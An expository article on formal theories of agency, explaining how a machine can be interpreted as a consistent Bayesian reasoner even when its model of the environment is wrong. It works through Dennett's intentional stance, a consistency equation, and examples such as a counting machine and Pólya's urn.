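# Consistent interpretations and correct models: how an agent can reason coherently from a wrong model of its environment

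## An agent, its model and its environment

In the theory of agency, an agent is a system that forms beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. It does both using a model, which is a set of assumptions about how the world changes and how it produces what the agent observes. An agent can reason faultlessly or badly whether or not its model is correct. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) formalized faultless reasoning from a wrong model in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. Biehl and Virgo (2022) extended this work from beliefs to goals and actions in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*.

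A driver with an outdated map is an everyday example of an agent reasoning coherently from a wrong model. In January 2024, vehicles in Edinburgh repeatedly ended up on a flight of steps in Greenside Lane, a street that cars had once been able to use. Fortune (2024) repeated one delivery driver's account that he was following his satnav and remembered coming down that way before. If the device correctly computed the best route on its stored map and the driver followed every instruction, the van ended up on the steps without any mistake in reasoning. Driving more carefully by the same map would not have helped. The American government's advice for such cases, *How to Fix or Report a Mapping Problem*, begins with updating the device's software and map data.

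We can ask three questions about this driver. The question of consistency is whether his beliefs and actions fit together. They do, because he believed what the map and his memory supported, and he took the turn that those beliefs favoured. The question of correctness is whether his model fits the world, and in Greenside Lane it does not. The question of success is whether he gets what he wants, and he does not.

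The answers can vary independently. A driver with the same old map whose route avoids every altered street has a partly false model but arrives on time. Another driver misreads the old map, turns left where the route went right, and accidentally avoids the steps. A driver with an accurate map who knows exactly how often trees fall across the road can still encounter a fallen tree.

### Machines, beliefs and decision problems

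To ask the three questions about anything other than a person, we need a description of the system that does not presuppose beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor use a machine, which is a system whose internal state changes, perhaps randomly, in response to inputs. Formally, it consists of a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule $\mu$ that gives the probability $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$ that the next state is $m'$ when the current state is $m$ and the input is $i$.

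A simple example is a counting machine whose inputs are $+1$ and $-1$. Its state $k$ is the number of $+1$ inputs received so far minus the number of $-1$ inputs. After the inputs $+1, +1, -1$ it is in state 1, the same state it would be in after a single $+1$. This description does not attribute any beliefs to the machine.

Biehl and Virgo add outputs by using stochastic Moore machines, whose state may change at random but whose output depends only on the current state. "Machine" is an abstract term here. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of formalism for organisms and robots, and stress that it is only a way to describe systems that influence each other in discrete time steps.

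The true environment is the process that produces the machine's inputs and responds to its outputs. In the version of the loop that Virgo and his co-authors set out in 2025, the machine first gives an output. The environment then changes in response and returns an input, and finally the machine's state changes. The environment affects the machine only through these inputs.

An agent therefore needs beliefs about things it does not observe. A hidden state is a variable in the agent's model that stands for such a thing, such as whether the lane around the corner is open to cars. The world may contain nothing that corresponds to it. For example, a driver with an old map can hold careful beliefs about the traffic on a road that no longer exists.

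A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over hidden states. Bayes' rule fixes how it should change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\Pr(H \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H)\,\Pr(H)}{\Pr(E)}.$$

Here $\Pr(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and $\Pr(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, its probability afterwards.

Suppose a driver gives probability 0.9 to the lane being open, and then sees a roadworks sign at the corner. She assumes that such a sign stands there on 10% of days when the lane is open and 80% of days when it is closed. The "open" hypothesis gets weight $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the "closed" hypothesis gets $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. Her new probability that the lane is open is $0.09 / 0.17$, or about 0.53. The posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, as *A Demon that remembers* (2026),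 a paper on quantum thermodynamics, also notes about its own agents. If she sees a second sign, which she takes to be independent of the first and equally informative, the probability falls to about 0.12.

The figures of one in ten and eight in ten come from her model, and applying Bayes' rule does not check whether they are accurate. If workmen in fact leave signs at that corner whatever the state of the lane, her arithmetic is still right, but the sign is no evidence about the lane.

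When hidden states change over time and the agent's actions affect them, the same rule takes a longer form. Write $\kappa(h', s \mid h, a)$ for the probability, according to the model, that a hidden state $h$ and an action $a$ lead to a next hidden state $h'$ and an observation $s$. An agent with belief $b$ that takes action $a$ and observes $s$ should move to the belief

$$b'(h') = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)}{\sum_{h, h''} \kappa(h'', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)}.$$

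The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which the modelled world could have arrived at $h'$ while producing the observation. The denominator is the total probability of the observation under the model. The formula is therefore undefined for an observation that has zero probability under the model.

What remains is a goal. Biehl and Virgo take theirs from a standard tool of planning research, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a decision problem with five parts, $(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{S}, \kappa, r)$:

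- $\mathcal{H}$, the set of hidden states, for instance "lane open" and "lane closed";
- $\mathcal{A}$, the set of actions, such as taking the lane or going round;
- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of observations, such as "sign" and "no sign";
- $\kappa$, the transition rule just described;
- $r$, the reward, a number $r(h, a)$ for taking action $a$ in hidden state $h$.

The word "Markov" means that the current hidden state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, with no further help from the past. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. To solve the problem is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward,

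$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(h_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Biehl and Virgo use a POMDP to describe the task that a system can be interpreted as facing according to its own model, whereas engineers usually use one to describe a task that a robot actually faces. The machine never observes its rewards, and neither the rewards nor the hidden states have to exist physically, so the POMDP is suitable for describing agents that are wrong about their situation. This use also raises the question of what justifies interpreting a machine this way.

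### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had given the best-known answer to that question decades earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He considers a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player could work from the physics of the circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from the program, assuming the computer runs as designed, which he calls the design stance. Neither approach is feasible against a good chess computer. The player does better to ask which move would be most rational, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has, including any misinformation. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, in which one treats a system as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do.

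Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense, and that being a believer requires nothing more. Even a thermostat qualifies in a small way, since one can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough.

An obvious objection to the thesis is that it would count everything as having beliefs. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He replies that the attribution adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

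That reply seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett considers Robert Nozick's example of Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and so don't need the intentional stance. He argues that people would still be believers, because observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. A Martian might predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers in placing an order for 500 shares, but it would miss a real pattern if it did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

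Dennett's recipe for attributing beliefs makes it hard to identify an agent that is entirely wrong about its surroundings. The recipe starts with the beliefs that the system ought to have, given its place in the world, and these are mostly the relevant truths that its experience has made available. False beliefs are possible, but they need a special explanation and are exceptions against a background of true ones. For example, someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool still correctly believes that he is sitting in a bar near the stool.

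### Consistency instead of prediction

Biehl and Virgo keep Dennett's idea of interpreting a physical system as a rational agent, but change the test. They ask whether the system's physical dynamics are consistent with the interpretation, rather than whether the interpretation predicts behaviour better than physics does. They assume that one already knows how the system works physically, which they admit is a strong assumption. Dennett's Martians, who know all the physics, could carry out this check.

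Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts a predictable system as an intentional system "whatever its innards", but the check proposed by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor depends on the system's internal states. In their account, an interpretation has two parts: a map that assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine, and a model of how hidden states change and produce inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

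They call a machine together with such an interpretation a reasoner. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP, where the beliefs update consistently and the outputs are the optimal actions for those beliefs. They offer this as one example of a precise definition, and say they did not choose its assumptions to describe living things realistically. The definition requires exact Bayesian updating, for instance, so it excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule.

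Virgo and colleagues (2021), like Dennett, leave the observer a choice, because one machine can have several consistent interpretations and its internal dynamics don't determine which is right. Dennett's problem that even a lectern can be interpreted as an agent also remains, since every machine has an interpretation with a trivial model, in which there is nothing to learn. In the same line of research, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) and its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), return to interpreting only a system's outward behaviour, without its internal states. In these papers too, the environment that an observer attributes to the system as its belief may differ from the one it is actually in.

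Biehl and Virgo's central claim about the three questions is that whether a consistent interpretation exists depends only on the machine, while whether the model in that interpretation is correct also depends on the machine's environment. An agent with the wrong model will reason consistently to wrong conclusions, and actions that are optimal according to its model may be poor in the true environment.

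Biehl and Virgo trace the separation to the 2021 paper, which described beliefs that are "consistent but incorrect". They contrast it with the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which also interprets the internal states of physical systems as beliefs about the outside world. In its original form, however, that theory derives the system's model from the actual dynamics of the environment, so the model cannot differ from the environment. Biehl and Virgo consider this an interesting special case. In their own framework, an observer can choose the model independently of the environment, so the agent's model can be wrong. To their knowledge, the 2021 paper was the first to propose this within a theory of that kind.

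Virgo and colleagues mention that such an agent can arise when a system that reasons correctly in one environment later operates in another, where the same inferences no longer hold. In Edinburgh, the environment changed around the device. After the steps went in, a satnav with the old map still computed the same routes from the same data, as consistently as before, but its map of Greenside Lane was now wrong.

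## What makes an interpretation consistent

A satnav is consistent with its map if it computes the routes the map implies. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues defined a stricter test that applies to any machine. The test is an equation linking how the machine's states change to the beliefs an observer assigns to those states. The observer can check it one state and one input at a time.

An interpretation that satisfies the equation is called a Bayesian filtering interpretation. "Filtering" is an engineering term for tracking something hidden, and possibly changing, from a series of observations. A radar system does this when it follows an aircraft from noisy echoes.

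### The consistency equation

The equation combines three rules. Each is a kernel, which means that it gives a probability distribution for every value one puts into it.

- The machine kernel, $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$, is the machine's own rule for changing state, which an experimenter could in principle measure.
- The interpretation map, $\psi(h \mid m)$, is the probability of the hidden state $h$ according to the belief that goes with machine state $m$. It works as a lookup table from states to beliefs, so nothing in the machine has to draw a hidden state at random.
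- The model kernel, $\kappa(h', i \mid h)$, is the probability, in the modelled world, that the hidden state $h$ turns into $h'$ and produces the input $i$. It is the transition rule of a POMDP without the actions, with the machine's input $i$ as the observation.

The machine kernel is a given, while the observer chooses the map and the model. Together, the map and the model imply two forecasts for each machine state:

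$$J(h', i \mid m) = \sum_{h} \psi(h \mid m)\,\kappa(h', i \mid h), \qquad F(i \mid m) = \sum_{h'} J(h', i \mid m).$$

$J$ is the joint probability, according to the belief that goes with $m$, that the next input will be $i$ and the hidden state will then be $h'$. $F$ is the probability that the next input will be $i$, whatever the hidden state is.

The interpretation is consistent if, for all machine states $m$ and $m'$, every input $i$ and every hidden state $h'$,

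$$J(h', i \mid m)\;\mu(m' \mid i, m) \;=\; F(i \mid m)\;\psi(h' \mid m')\;\mu(m' \mid i, m).$$

The left side is the forecast probability of getting input $i$ and ending in hidden state $h'$, times the actual probability that the machine moves to $m'$ on that input. The right side is the forecast probability of the input alone, times the probability of $h'$ under the belief that goes with the new state $m'$, times the same probability of the move.

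The factor $\mu$ works as a switch. If the machine cannot move from $m$ to $m'$ on input $i$, both sides are zero and the equation holds automatically. If it can, $\mu$ cancels and leaves

$$J(h', i \mid m) = F(i \mid m)\;\psi(h' \mid m').$$

This is the product rule, which says that the probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. When $F(i \mid m)$ is above zero, dividing by it gives $\psi(h' \mid m') = J(h', i \mid m) / F(i \mid m)$. This is Bayes' rule for hidden states that change, with $\psi(\cdot \mid m)$ as the old belief and $\psi(\cdot \mid m')$ as the new one. Biehl and Virgo derive the same result for their version of the equation, which adds an action for each machine state.

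No term in the equation refers to the true environment. The equation also depends only on whether $\mu$ is zero for each of the machine's transitions, so a transition with a probability of one in a million constrains the beliefs as much as a certain one. If a machine can move at random to either of two states on the same input, and the model allows that input, both states must have the same belief. An interpretation can therefore ignore physical differences between states that make no difference to what the machine has "learned".

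The equation covers only a single step, but Virgo and colleagues proved that for deterministic machines, whose next state is never random, it implies consistency over any series of inputs that the model allows. After the series, the belief that goes with the machine's state is the one a statistician would get by conditioning the initial belief on all the inputs at once. Virgo and colleagues expect the same to hold for machines that change at random.

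### Clocks and Kalman filters

A clock is one of the simplest machines that has a consistent interpretation. Its state is the hour on the dial, which advances by one at each step whatever the input. Suppose the hidden state is the hour of the day, and the model also advances it by one at each step while producing inputs that are pure noise. The interpretation maps each dial position to certainty about the corresponding hour. After any input, Bayes' rule requires certainty about the next hour, and the next dial position maps to that belief. The interpretation is still consistent if the clock is set an hour slow.

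Some control systems have interpretations of the same kind. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) studied controllers that have brought a system to its target and no longer react to the system's state. They proved that one can interpret such a controller as having beliefs that track the hidden state from step to step, even though its observations don't affect those beliefs.

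Most practical filters respond to their inputs. The standard example is the Kalman filter, which Virgo uses in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (2023) to explain how a few numbers can represent a belief. The filter's belief is always a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so the filter only has to store the parameters of the curve. In one dimension, these are its centre and its variance, a measure of its width.

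Suppose the stored belief about a vehicle's position is centred on 10 metres with variance 3. The model adds a random drift with variance 1 between readings, so the forecast has variance 4. The sensor's noise also has variance 4, and the next reading is 14 metres. The forecast and the reading are equally reliable, so the new belief is centred halfway between them, at 12 metres, with variance 2. The filter computes this with simple arithmetic on two stored numbers, the centre and the variance. If we map each pair of numbers to the curve it describes, the filter has a consistent interpretation.

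An engineer who designs a Kalman filter starts with a model and looks for an update rule that implements it. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor instead start with an update rule, which may belong to a system that nobody designed, and ask which maps and models would make it a case of Bayesian filtering.

### When the hidden state never changes

Bayesian inference, in the sense these authors use, is the special case of filtering in which the hidden state is unknown but fixed. An example is the bias of a coin that someone tosses again and again. The model then reduces to a simpler rule $\phi(i \mid h)$, the probability of input $i$ if the hidden state is $h$. For every transition that the machine can make, the consistency equation becomes

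$$\psi(h \mid m)\,\phi(i \mid h) = F(i \mid m)\,\psi(h \mid m').$$

This matches the usual form of Bayes' rule term by term. The prior probability of $h$, times the probability of the input given $h$, equals the overall probability of the input times the posterior probability of $h$.

Statisticians already have many examples of consistent interpretations, which come from conjugate priors. A family of distributions is a conjugate prior for a model if a prior from the family always leads to a posterior from the same family. An analyst can then update by changing a few parameters instead of recalculating the whole distribution. Virgo and colleagues point out that every conjugate prior gives a deterministic machine with a consistent interpretation. The parameters are the machine's states, the formula for updating them is its machine kernel, and the family of distributions is its interpretation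 map.

One of their examples is a machine with two tallies. Its inputs are $+1$ and $-1$, and its state $(n_+, n_-)$ consists of two whole numbers that both start at 1. An input of $+1$ adds one to $n_+$, and an input of $-1$ adds one to $n_-$. The model is a coin with an unknown chance $x$ of giving $+1$, where $x$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The map takes each state to a Beta distribution, with density

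$$\frac{x^{\,n_+ - 1}\,(1-x)^{\,n_- - 1}}{B(n_+, n_-)},$$

where $B$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1.

At the start the density is flat, so all values of $x$ are equally plausible. After one $+1$, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $x$ and rescales it to $2x$, which is the density for the state $(2,1)$. The average value of $x$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Each further $+1$ raises the exponent of $x$ in the density by one, and the machine adds one to $n_+$ to match.

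### The counting machine

Virgo and colleagues interpret the counting machine, whose state $k$ is the number of $+1$ inputs minus the number of $-1$ inputs, using a model with only two hidden states. In this model, each input is the result of tossing the same coin, which is either A or B. Coin A gives $+1$ with probability 0.75, and coin B with probability 0.25. Before any toss, the two coins are equally likely.

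Suppose that the machine has received $u$ inputs of $+1$ and $d$ inputs of $-1$. The probability of that series is $0.75^u \times 0.25^d$ with coin A and $0.25^u \times 0.75^d$ with coin B. Since the prior odds are even, the posterior odds of A against B are the ratio of these two numbers:

$$\frac{0.75^u \, 0.25^d}{0.25^u \, 0.75^d} = 3^{u} \cdot 3^{-d} = 3^{\,u-d} = 3^k.$$

The odds depend on the inputs only through $k$, so the machine's single number is all that a Bayesian with this model needs to remember. Converting odds to a probability gives the interpretation map:

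$$\psi(A \mid k) = \frac{3^k}{1 + 3^k}, \qquad \psi(B \mid k) = \frac{1}{1 + 3^k}.$$

| State $k$ | Odds of coin A against coin B | Belief in coin A |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |

We can check the updates from state 1, where the belief in coin A is 0.75. The forecast probability of another $+1$ is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$. If $+1$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives coin A a new probability of $0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9$, which matches the belief in state 2, where the machine moves. If $-1$ arrives instead, Bayes' rule gives $0.1875 / 0.375 = 0.5$, the belief in state 0. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule in every state, because a $+1$ multiplies the odds by 3 and a $-1$ divides them by 3.

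The machine is in state 1 after a single $+1$, and also after 51 inputs of $+1$ and 50 of $-1$. Bayes' rule requires the same belief, 0.75, in both cases, because the model contains only two coins and the 50 matched pairs of inputs are equally likely under both. An onlooker might take the longer series as a sign of a fair coin, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

The inputs do not have to come from a coin. If they strictly alternate, starting with $+1$, the machine switches between states 1 and 0, and its belief in coin A switches between 0.75 and 0.5. Each update is correct according to the model. But the model treats the inputs as independent tosses, so no belief it allows can represent the pattern.

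### One machine, many models

The chances of 0.75 and 0.25 are the observer's choice, and the counting machine works just as well with others. Let coin A give $+1$ with chance $p$ and coin B with chance $1-p$, where $p$ is any number strictly between 0 and 1. Each $+1$ now multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$ and each $-1$ divides them by the same amount, so the odds in state $k$ are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}.$$

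The equation holds for every such $p$. The machine's behaviour is the same throughout, but the beliefs differ:

| Chance of $+1$ with coins A and B | Belief in coin A at $k=1$ | At $k=2$ | At $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.999 |

Examining every part of the machine would not show whether state 2 stands for a weak belief or near certainty. The machine's structure doesn't determine the prior odds either. With the original coins and prior odds of 3 to 1 for coin A, state 0 stands for a belief of 0.75 and state 1 for 0.9, and every update still obeys Bayes' rule.

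The machine's dynamics rule out some models. Suppose that coin A has a 0.75 chance of producing $+1$ and coin B is fair. A $+1$ followed by a $-1$ returns the machine to its starting state, so it must also restore the original belief. Under this model, the two inputs multiply the weight of coin A by $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$ and the weight of coin B by $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If the machine started in state 0 with an even belief, its belief in coin A should now be 0.43, but it is back in state 0, where the belief is even. In general, a $+1$ and a $-1$ multiply the weight of a coin with chance $p$ of producing $+1$ by $p(1-p)$, which is the same for two different coins only if their chances add up to 1. This is why the two-tally machine's model, in which the coin can have any bias, fails on the counting machine.

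However, Virgo and colleagues show that the counting machine's interpretation also works for the two-tally machine. The difference between the tallies changes exactly as $k$ does, so an observer can subtract one from the other and look up the two-coin belief. The two-tally machine therefore has two consistent interpretations that make different predictions. In the state $(52, 51)$, the model with every possible bias gives the next $+1$ a probability of 52/103, or about 0.505, while the two-coin model gives it a probability of 0.625.

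The machine's dynamics do not determine which of its consistent interpretations is right, but Virgo and colleagues suggest that a wider context might. For example, a designer may have intended the device to tell two particular coins apart, or evolution may have selected an organism for a particular kind of inference. In their 2025 paper on regulators, they add that asking which interpretation is correct makes sense only as a question about something outside the system, such as its designer's intention.

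### Inputs that the model rules out

An input is subjectively impossible in a given state if the belief and the model together give it probability zero, so that $F(i \mid m) = 0$. The true environment may still produce that input. Bayes' rule is then undefined, but the consistency equation involves no division. It reduces to $0 = 0$ whatever belief goes with the next state, so any belief is allowed after such an input. Virgo and colleagues compare this to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

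One example is a machine with three states, $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and two inputs, 1 and 2. In the model, the hidden state never changes and is either $h_1$, which always produces input 1, or $h_2$, which always produces input 2. The belief in $m_0$ gives each hidden state probability 1/2, the belief in $m_1$ gives $h_1$ probability 1, and the belief in $m_2$ gives $h_2$ probability 1.

From $m_0$, input 1 takes the machine to $m_1$ and input 2 takes it to $m_2$. Both moves are correct because a single input reveals the hidden state. Input 1 then leaves the machine in $m_1$, which is also correct. But if input 2 arrives while the machine is in $m_1$, the machine moves at random. Under the model, this input cannot occur, because the hidden state is certainly $h_1$ and never changes. The interpretation therefore remains consistent even if the machine ends up certain of $h_2$ or undecided.

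Now consider a variant without the randomness, in which input 2 always takes the machine from $m_1$ to $m_2$ and input 1 always takes it back, so the machine simply records its latest input. Its interpretation is still consistent, although the belief jumps from certainty of $h_1$ to certainty of $h_2$, which Bayes' rule could never produce. An observer can account for the jump by changing the model while keeping the same machine and map. Suppose that the hidden state has a 10% chance of switching at each step, and that the input always reveals the new hidden state. In $m_1$, input 2 then has probability 0.1 instead of 0, and Bayes' rule requires certainty of $h_2$ once it arrives.

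Virgo and colleagues call their treatment of impossible inputs the minimal assumption and list stricter alternatives. One could leave some machine states without a belief, add conditions that keep beliefs meaningful after an impossible input, or accept only models in which no input is impossible. Each choice would define interpretation slightly differently.

### Machines with only trivial interpretations

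An interpretation map is trivial if it assigns the same belief to every state of the machine. For some machines no other map is possible. Suppose that a finite machine can move from any state to any state on any input, so that $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$ is always above zero. Virgo and colleagues show in a few steps that all its interpretations are trivial:

1. Since every transition is possible, $\mu$ cancels everywhere, and $J(h', i \mid m) = F(i \mid m)\,\psi(h' \mid m')$ holds for all $m$, $m'$, $i$ and $h'$.
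2. Pick any state $m$. The forecast probabilities $F(i \mid m)$ add up to 1 over the inputs, so at least one input has a forecast probability above zero. Pick such an input.
3. Divide by $F(i \mid m)$ to get $\psi(h' \mid m') = J(h', i \mid m) / F(i \mid m)$.
4. The right side does not contain $m'$. The belief $\psi(h' \mid m')$ is therefore the same for every $m'$.

Intuitively, the observer has to determine the machine's belief from its current state. If any state could have followed from any input, the state doesn't reliably record what has happened, and a belief that depended on it would sometimes violate Bayes' rule.

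The result makes the definition very sensitive to noise. Suppose a fault gives the three-state machine a one-in-a-million chance, at every step, of jumping to a random state. The machine would behave almost as before, but every transition would be possible, so it would lose all its non-trivial interpretations. Real memory chips can suffer faults too, and if a full physical description of a computer allowed a fault to turn any state into any other, the computer would have only a trivial interpretation under the definition. The counting machine has meaningful beliefs partly because its description leaves out such faults.

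A trivial interpretation can involve an elaborate model. In their paper on regulators, Virgo and colleagues use the example of a doorstop, which they treat as a machine with a single state. One could attribute to it the belief that the room is in one of the arrangements in which the door stays open, and that any such arrangement leads to another. The set of arrangements can be as complicated as one likes, but the belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues doubt that one should take such an interpretation seriously. The doorstop raises the same problem as Dennett's lectern.

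### The demand for exact updating

The equation either holds or fails, and it does not measure how close a machine comes to satisfying it. For example, a counting machine might stop at 5 and at −5, as a cheap physical counter could. With the original coins, state 5 stands for a belief of 243/244 (0.9959) in coin A. If another $+1$ arrives, Bayes' rule requires 729/730 (0.9986), but the counter stays at 5. This error of less than 0.3 percentage points makes the whole interpretation inconsistent.

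Changing the coins' chances gives the limited counter a non-trivial interpretation only if one coin always gives $+1$ and the other always gives $-1$. If both coins can give both results, an extra $+1$ at the limit always counts as evidence for one of them, unless the coins are identical or the belief is already certain. A belief that is certain at 5 must stay certain at every lower count, which makes the map trivial. With the coins that always give the same result, the belief is even at 0, certain of the first coin at every positive count and certain of the second at every negative one. This interpretation is consistent only because every input that contradicts the certainty is subjectively impossible.

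In the paper on regulators, Virgo and colleagues relax the standard by allowing the machine to lose information. They also treat a belief as a set of states that the world might be in, without probabilities. Suppose that a key is in one of three drawers, and someone opens the first and finds it empty. She may now believe that the key is in the second or third drawer, or she may still believe that it is in one of the three. She may not conclude that it is in the second, because the evidence does not rule out the third. This version is too coarse for the counting machine, because both coins can produce both inputs, so neither coin ever drops out of the set.

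To keep the concepts simple, Biehl and Virgo leave out approximate probabilistic updating, which the free energy principle covers. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar consistency equations exist for approximate filtering, and probably for non-Bayesian rules of reasoning. An equation for approximate filtering would need a limit on the error, so that a counter off by 0.3 percentage points could pass but a machine that ignores its evidence would still fail.

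## What makes a model correct

The counting machine passes the consistency test whatever produces its inputs, because the test doesn't involve the true environment. Correctness does depend on the environment, and we can compare a model with it in several ways. A model may have the same structure as the environment, predict the inputs the environment produces, correctly describe what would happen if someone interfered, or support a true belief at a particular moment. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

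### Structure and prediction

The strictest comparison is between transition probabilities. Let $\tau(x', i \mid x)$ be the probability that the true environment moves from state $x$ to state $x'$ and produces input $i$. The model $\kappa$ has the same structure if we can pair every hidden state with exactly one state of the environment, with none left over on either side, so that

$$\kappa(h', i \mid h) = \tau(x', i \mid x)$$

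whenever $h$ pairs with $x$ and $h'$ pairs with $x'$.

Hardly any model of a complicated environment could meet this standard. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) discusses theories in which the brain is a prediction machine that becomes a copy of its environment. Critics object that the environment is necessarily more complex than the brain. The paper uses behavioural equivalence, a weaker standard from theoretical computer science. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they emit the same observations over time, whatever their inner structure. For a machine without outputs, this means the model and the environment assign the same probability to every finite series of inputs.

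Pólya's urn shows how far the two standards can diverge. The urn starts with one ball marked $+1$ and one marked $-1$. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, sends its mark to the two-tally machine, and puts the ball back with a new one of the same mark. When the urn holds $n_+$ balls marked $+1$ and $n_-$ marked $-1$, the chance of drawing $+1$ is $n_+/(n_+ + n_-)$. The two-tally machine forecasts exactly this chance in the state $(n_+, n_-)$, although its model is a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. For example, the probability that the first two inputs are $+1$ is $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$ under both the urn and the coin model.

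No series of inputs, however long, could be evidence for the urn over the coin. But nothing in the model ever changes, whereas the urn's contents change with every draw, so the urn has no fixed bias for the machine to discover.

### What would happen if someone interfered

The coin and the urn differ once somebody intervenes. Suppose that before the first draw an experimenter looks into the urn, deliberately picks the $+1$ ball, and adds another $+1$ ball as the procedure requires. The next random draw now has a 2/3 chance of giving $+1$. The equivalent for a coin is to lay it on the table with the $+1$ side up. This neither changes the coin's bias nor gives any evidence about it, so the probability of $+1$ on the next toss remains 1/2. The two-tally machine's model is therefore correct for draws made without intervention but wrong about the effect of this one.

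An agent's own actions are also interventions, and a POMDP's transition rule covers them by giving a separate prediction for each action. But an interpretation can include actions that the machine does not perform. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden state.

For example, an observer could interpret the clock described earlier as having a model in which the position of its hand sets the hour of the day. In this model, it becomes four o'clock because the hand has moved on from three. The interpretation is consistent because the hand and the believed hour advance together. If the clock starts at the right time, all its beliefs about the hour are also true. The model's mistake would matter only if someone stopped the hand, because the hour would still advance.

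### True beliefs and correct models

A model describes what can happen, while a belief is about the current state of the environment. An observer can interpret a clock set an hour slow as having a correct model of how the hours pass but always a false belief about the current hour. The observer can also interpret a stopped clock as having a model in which the hour never changes. That model is false, but the belief that it is the hour shown is true twice a day. Most of the beliefs discussed here assign probabilities to possible states, so they are not simply true or false. They are more accurate the more probability they give to the actual state.

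McGregor and colleagues found a less obvious way for an agent to combine an accurate model with a false belief. In their framework, an agent's goal is to succeed at least once, and it may never learn whether it has. They proved that an observer can always interpret an optimal agent of this kind as updating its beliefs on both its observations and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. Similarly, a woman who has posted several copies of an important letter loses nothing by planning as if none has arrived, because if one has, nothing she does now matters.

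An agent can also hold a false belief because it lacks evidence. If the true process is among the hypotheses in its model, the agent may not have found it yet. A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is the true process, and in that case no evidence can lead the agent to believe in the true process.

### The counting machine in three worlds

We can illustrate this difference by keeping the counting machine's two-coin interpretation and changing only the source of its inputs. In the model, coin A gives $+1$ with probability 0.75 and coin B gives it with probability 0.25.

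First, suppose the source is a coin that gives $+1$ with probability 0.75. The model contains the truth, since coin A describes this source exactly. The machine may still be badly wrong for a while. With probability 1/16, the first two inputs are both $-1$ and the machine's belief in coin A falls to 0.10, which is the correct response to unlucky evidence. Each toss raises the count by 0.5 on average, so the average count after 20 tosses is 10. At that count, the odds in favor of coin A are 59,049 to 1.

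Now suppose the source is a fair coin. The model is misspecified, because neither of its coins is fair. The two hypotheses are equally bad, but the count still moves away from zero by chance. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% probability that it is at least 4 away from zero, and in each of those states the machine assigns at least 98% probability to one of the two wrong hypotheses.

The third world is the strict alternation described earlier, in which the machine's state alternates between 1 and 0 and its beliefs never represent the pattern. In state 1 it assigns a probability of 0.625 to another $+1$, but the next input is always $-1$.

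| Source of inputs | Is the source in the model? | Forecast probability of $+1$ | True probability of $+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with chance 0.75 | Yes, as coin A | Tends towards 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fair coin | No | Wanders between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Strict alternation | No | 0.5 in state 0, 0.625 in state 1 | 1 in state 0, 0 in state 1 |

Every update in all three worlds is consistent, since only the source of the inputs has changed.

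The alternating world differs from the model in its causal structure as well as its probabilities. In the model, the coin is a single, unchanging cause that influences each input separately. In the alternating world, the source changes at every step, and its current state determines what comes next. Virgo and colleagues describe a reasoner in this position as unable to perceive the correlations among its inputs.

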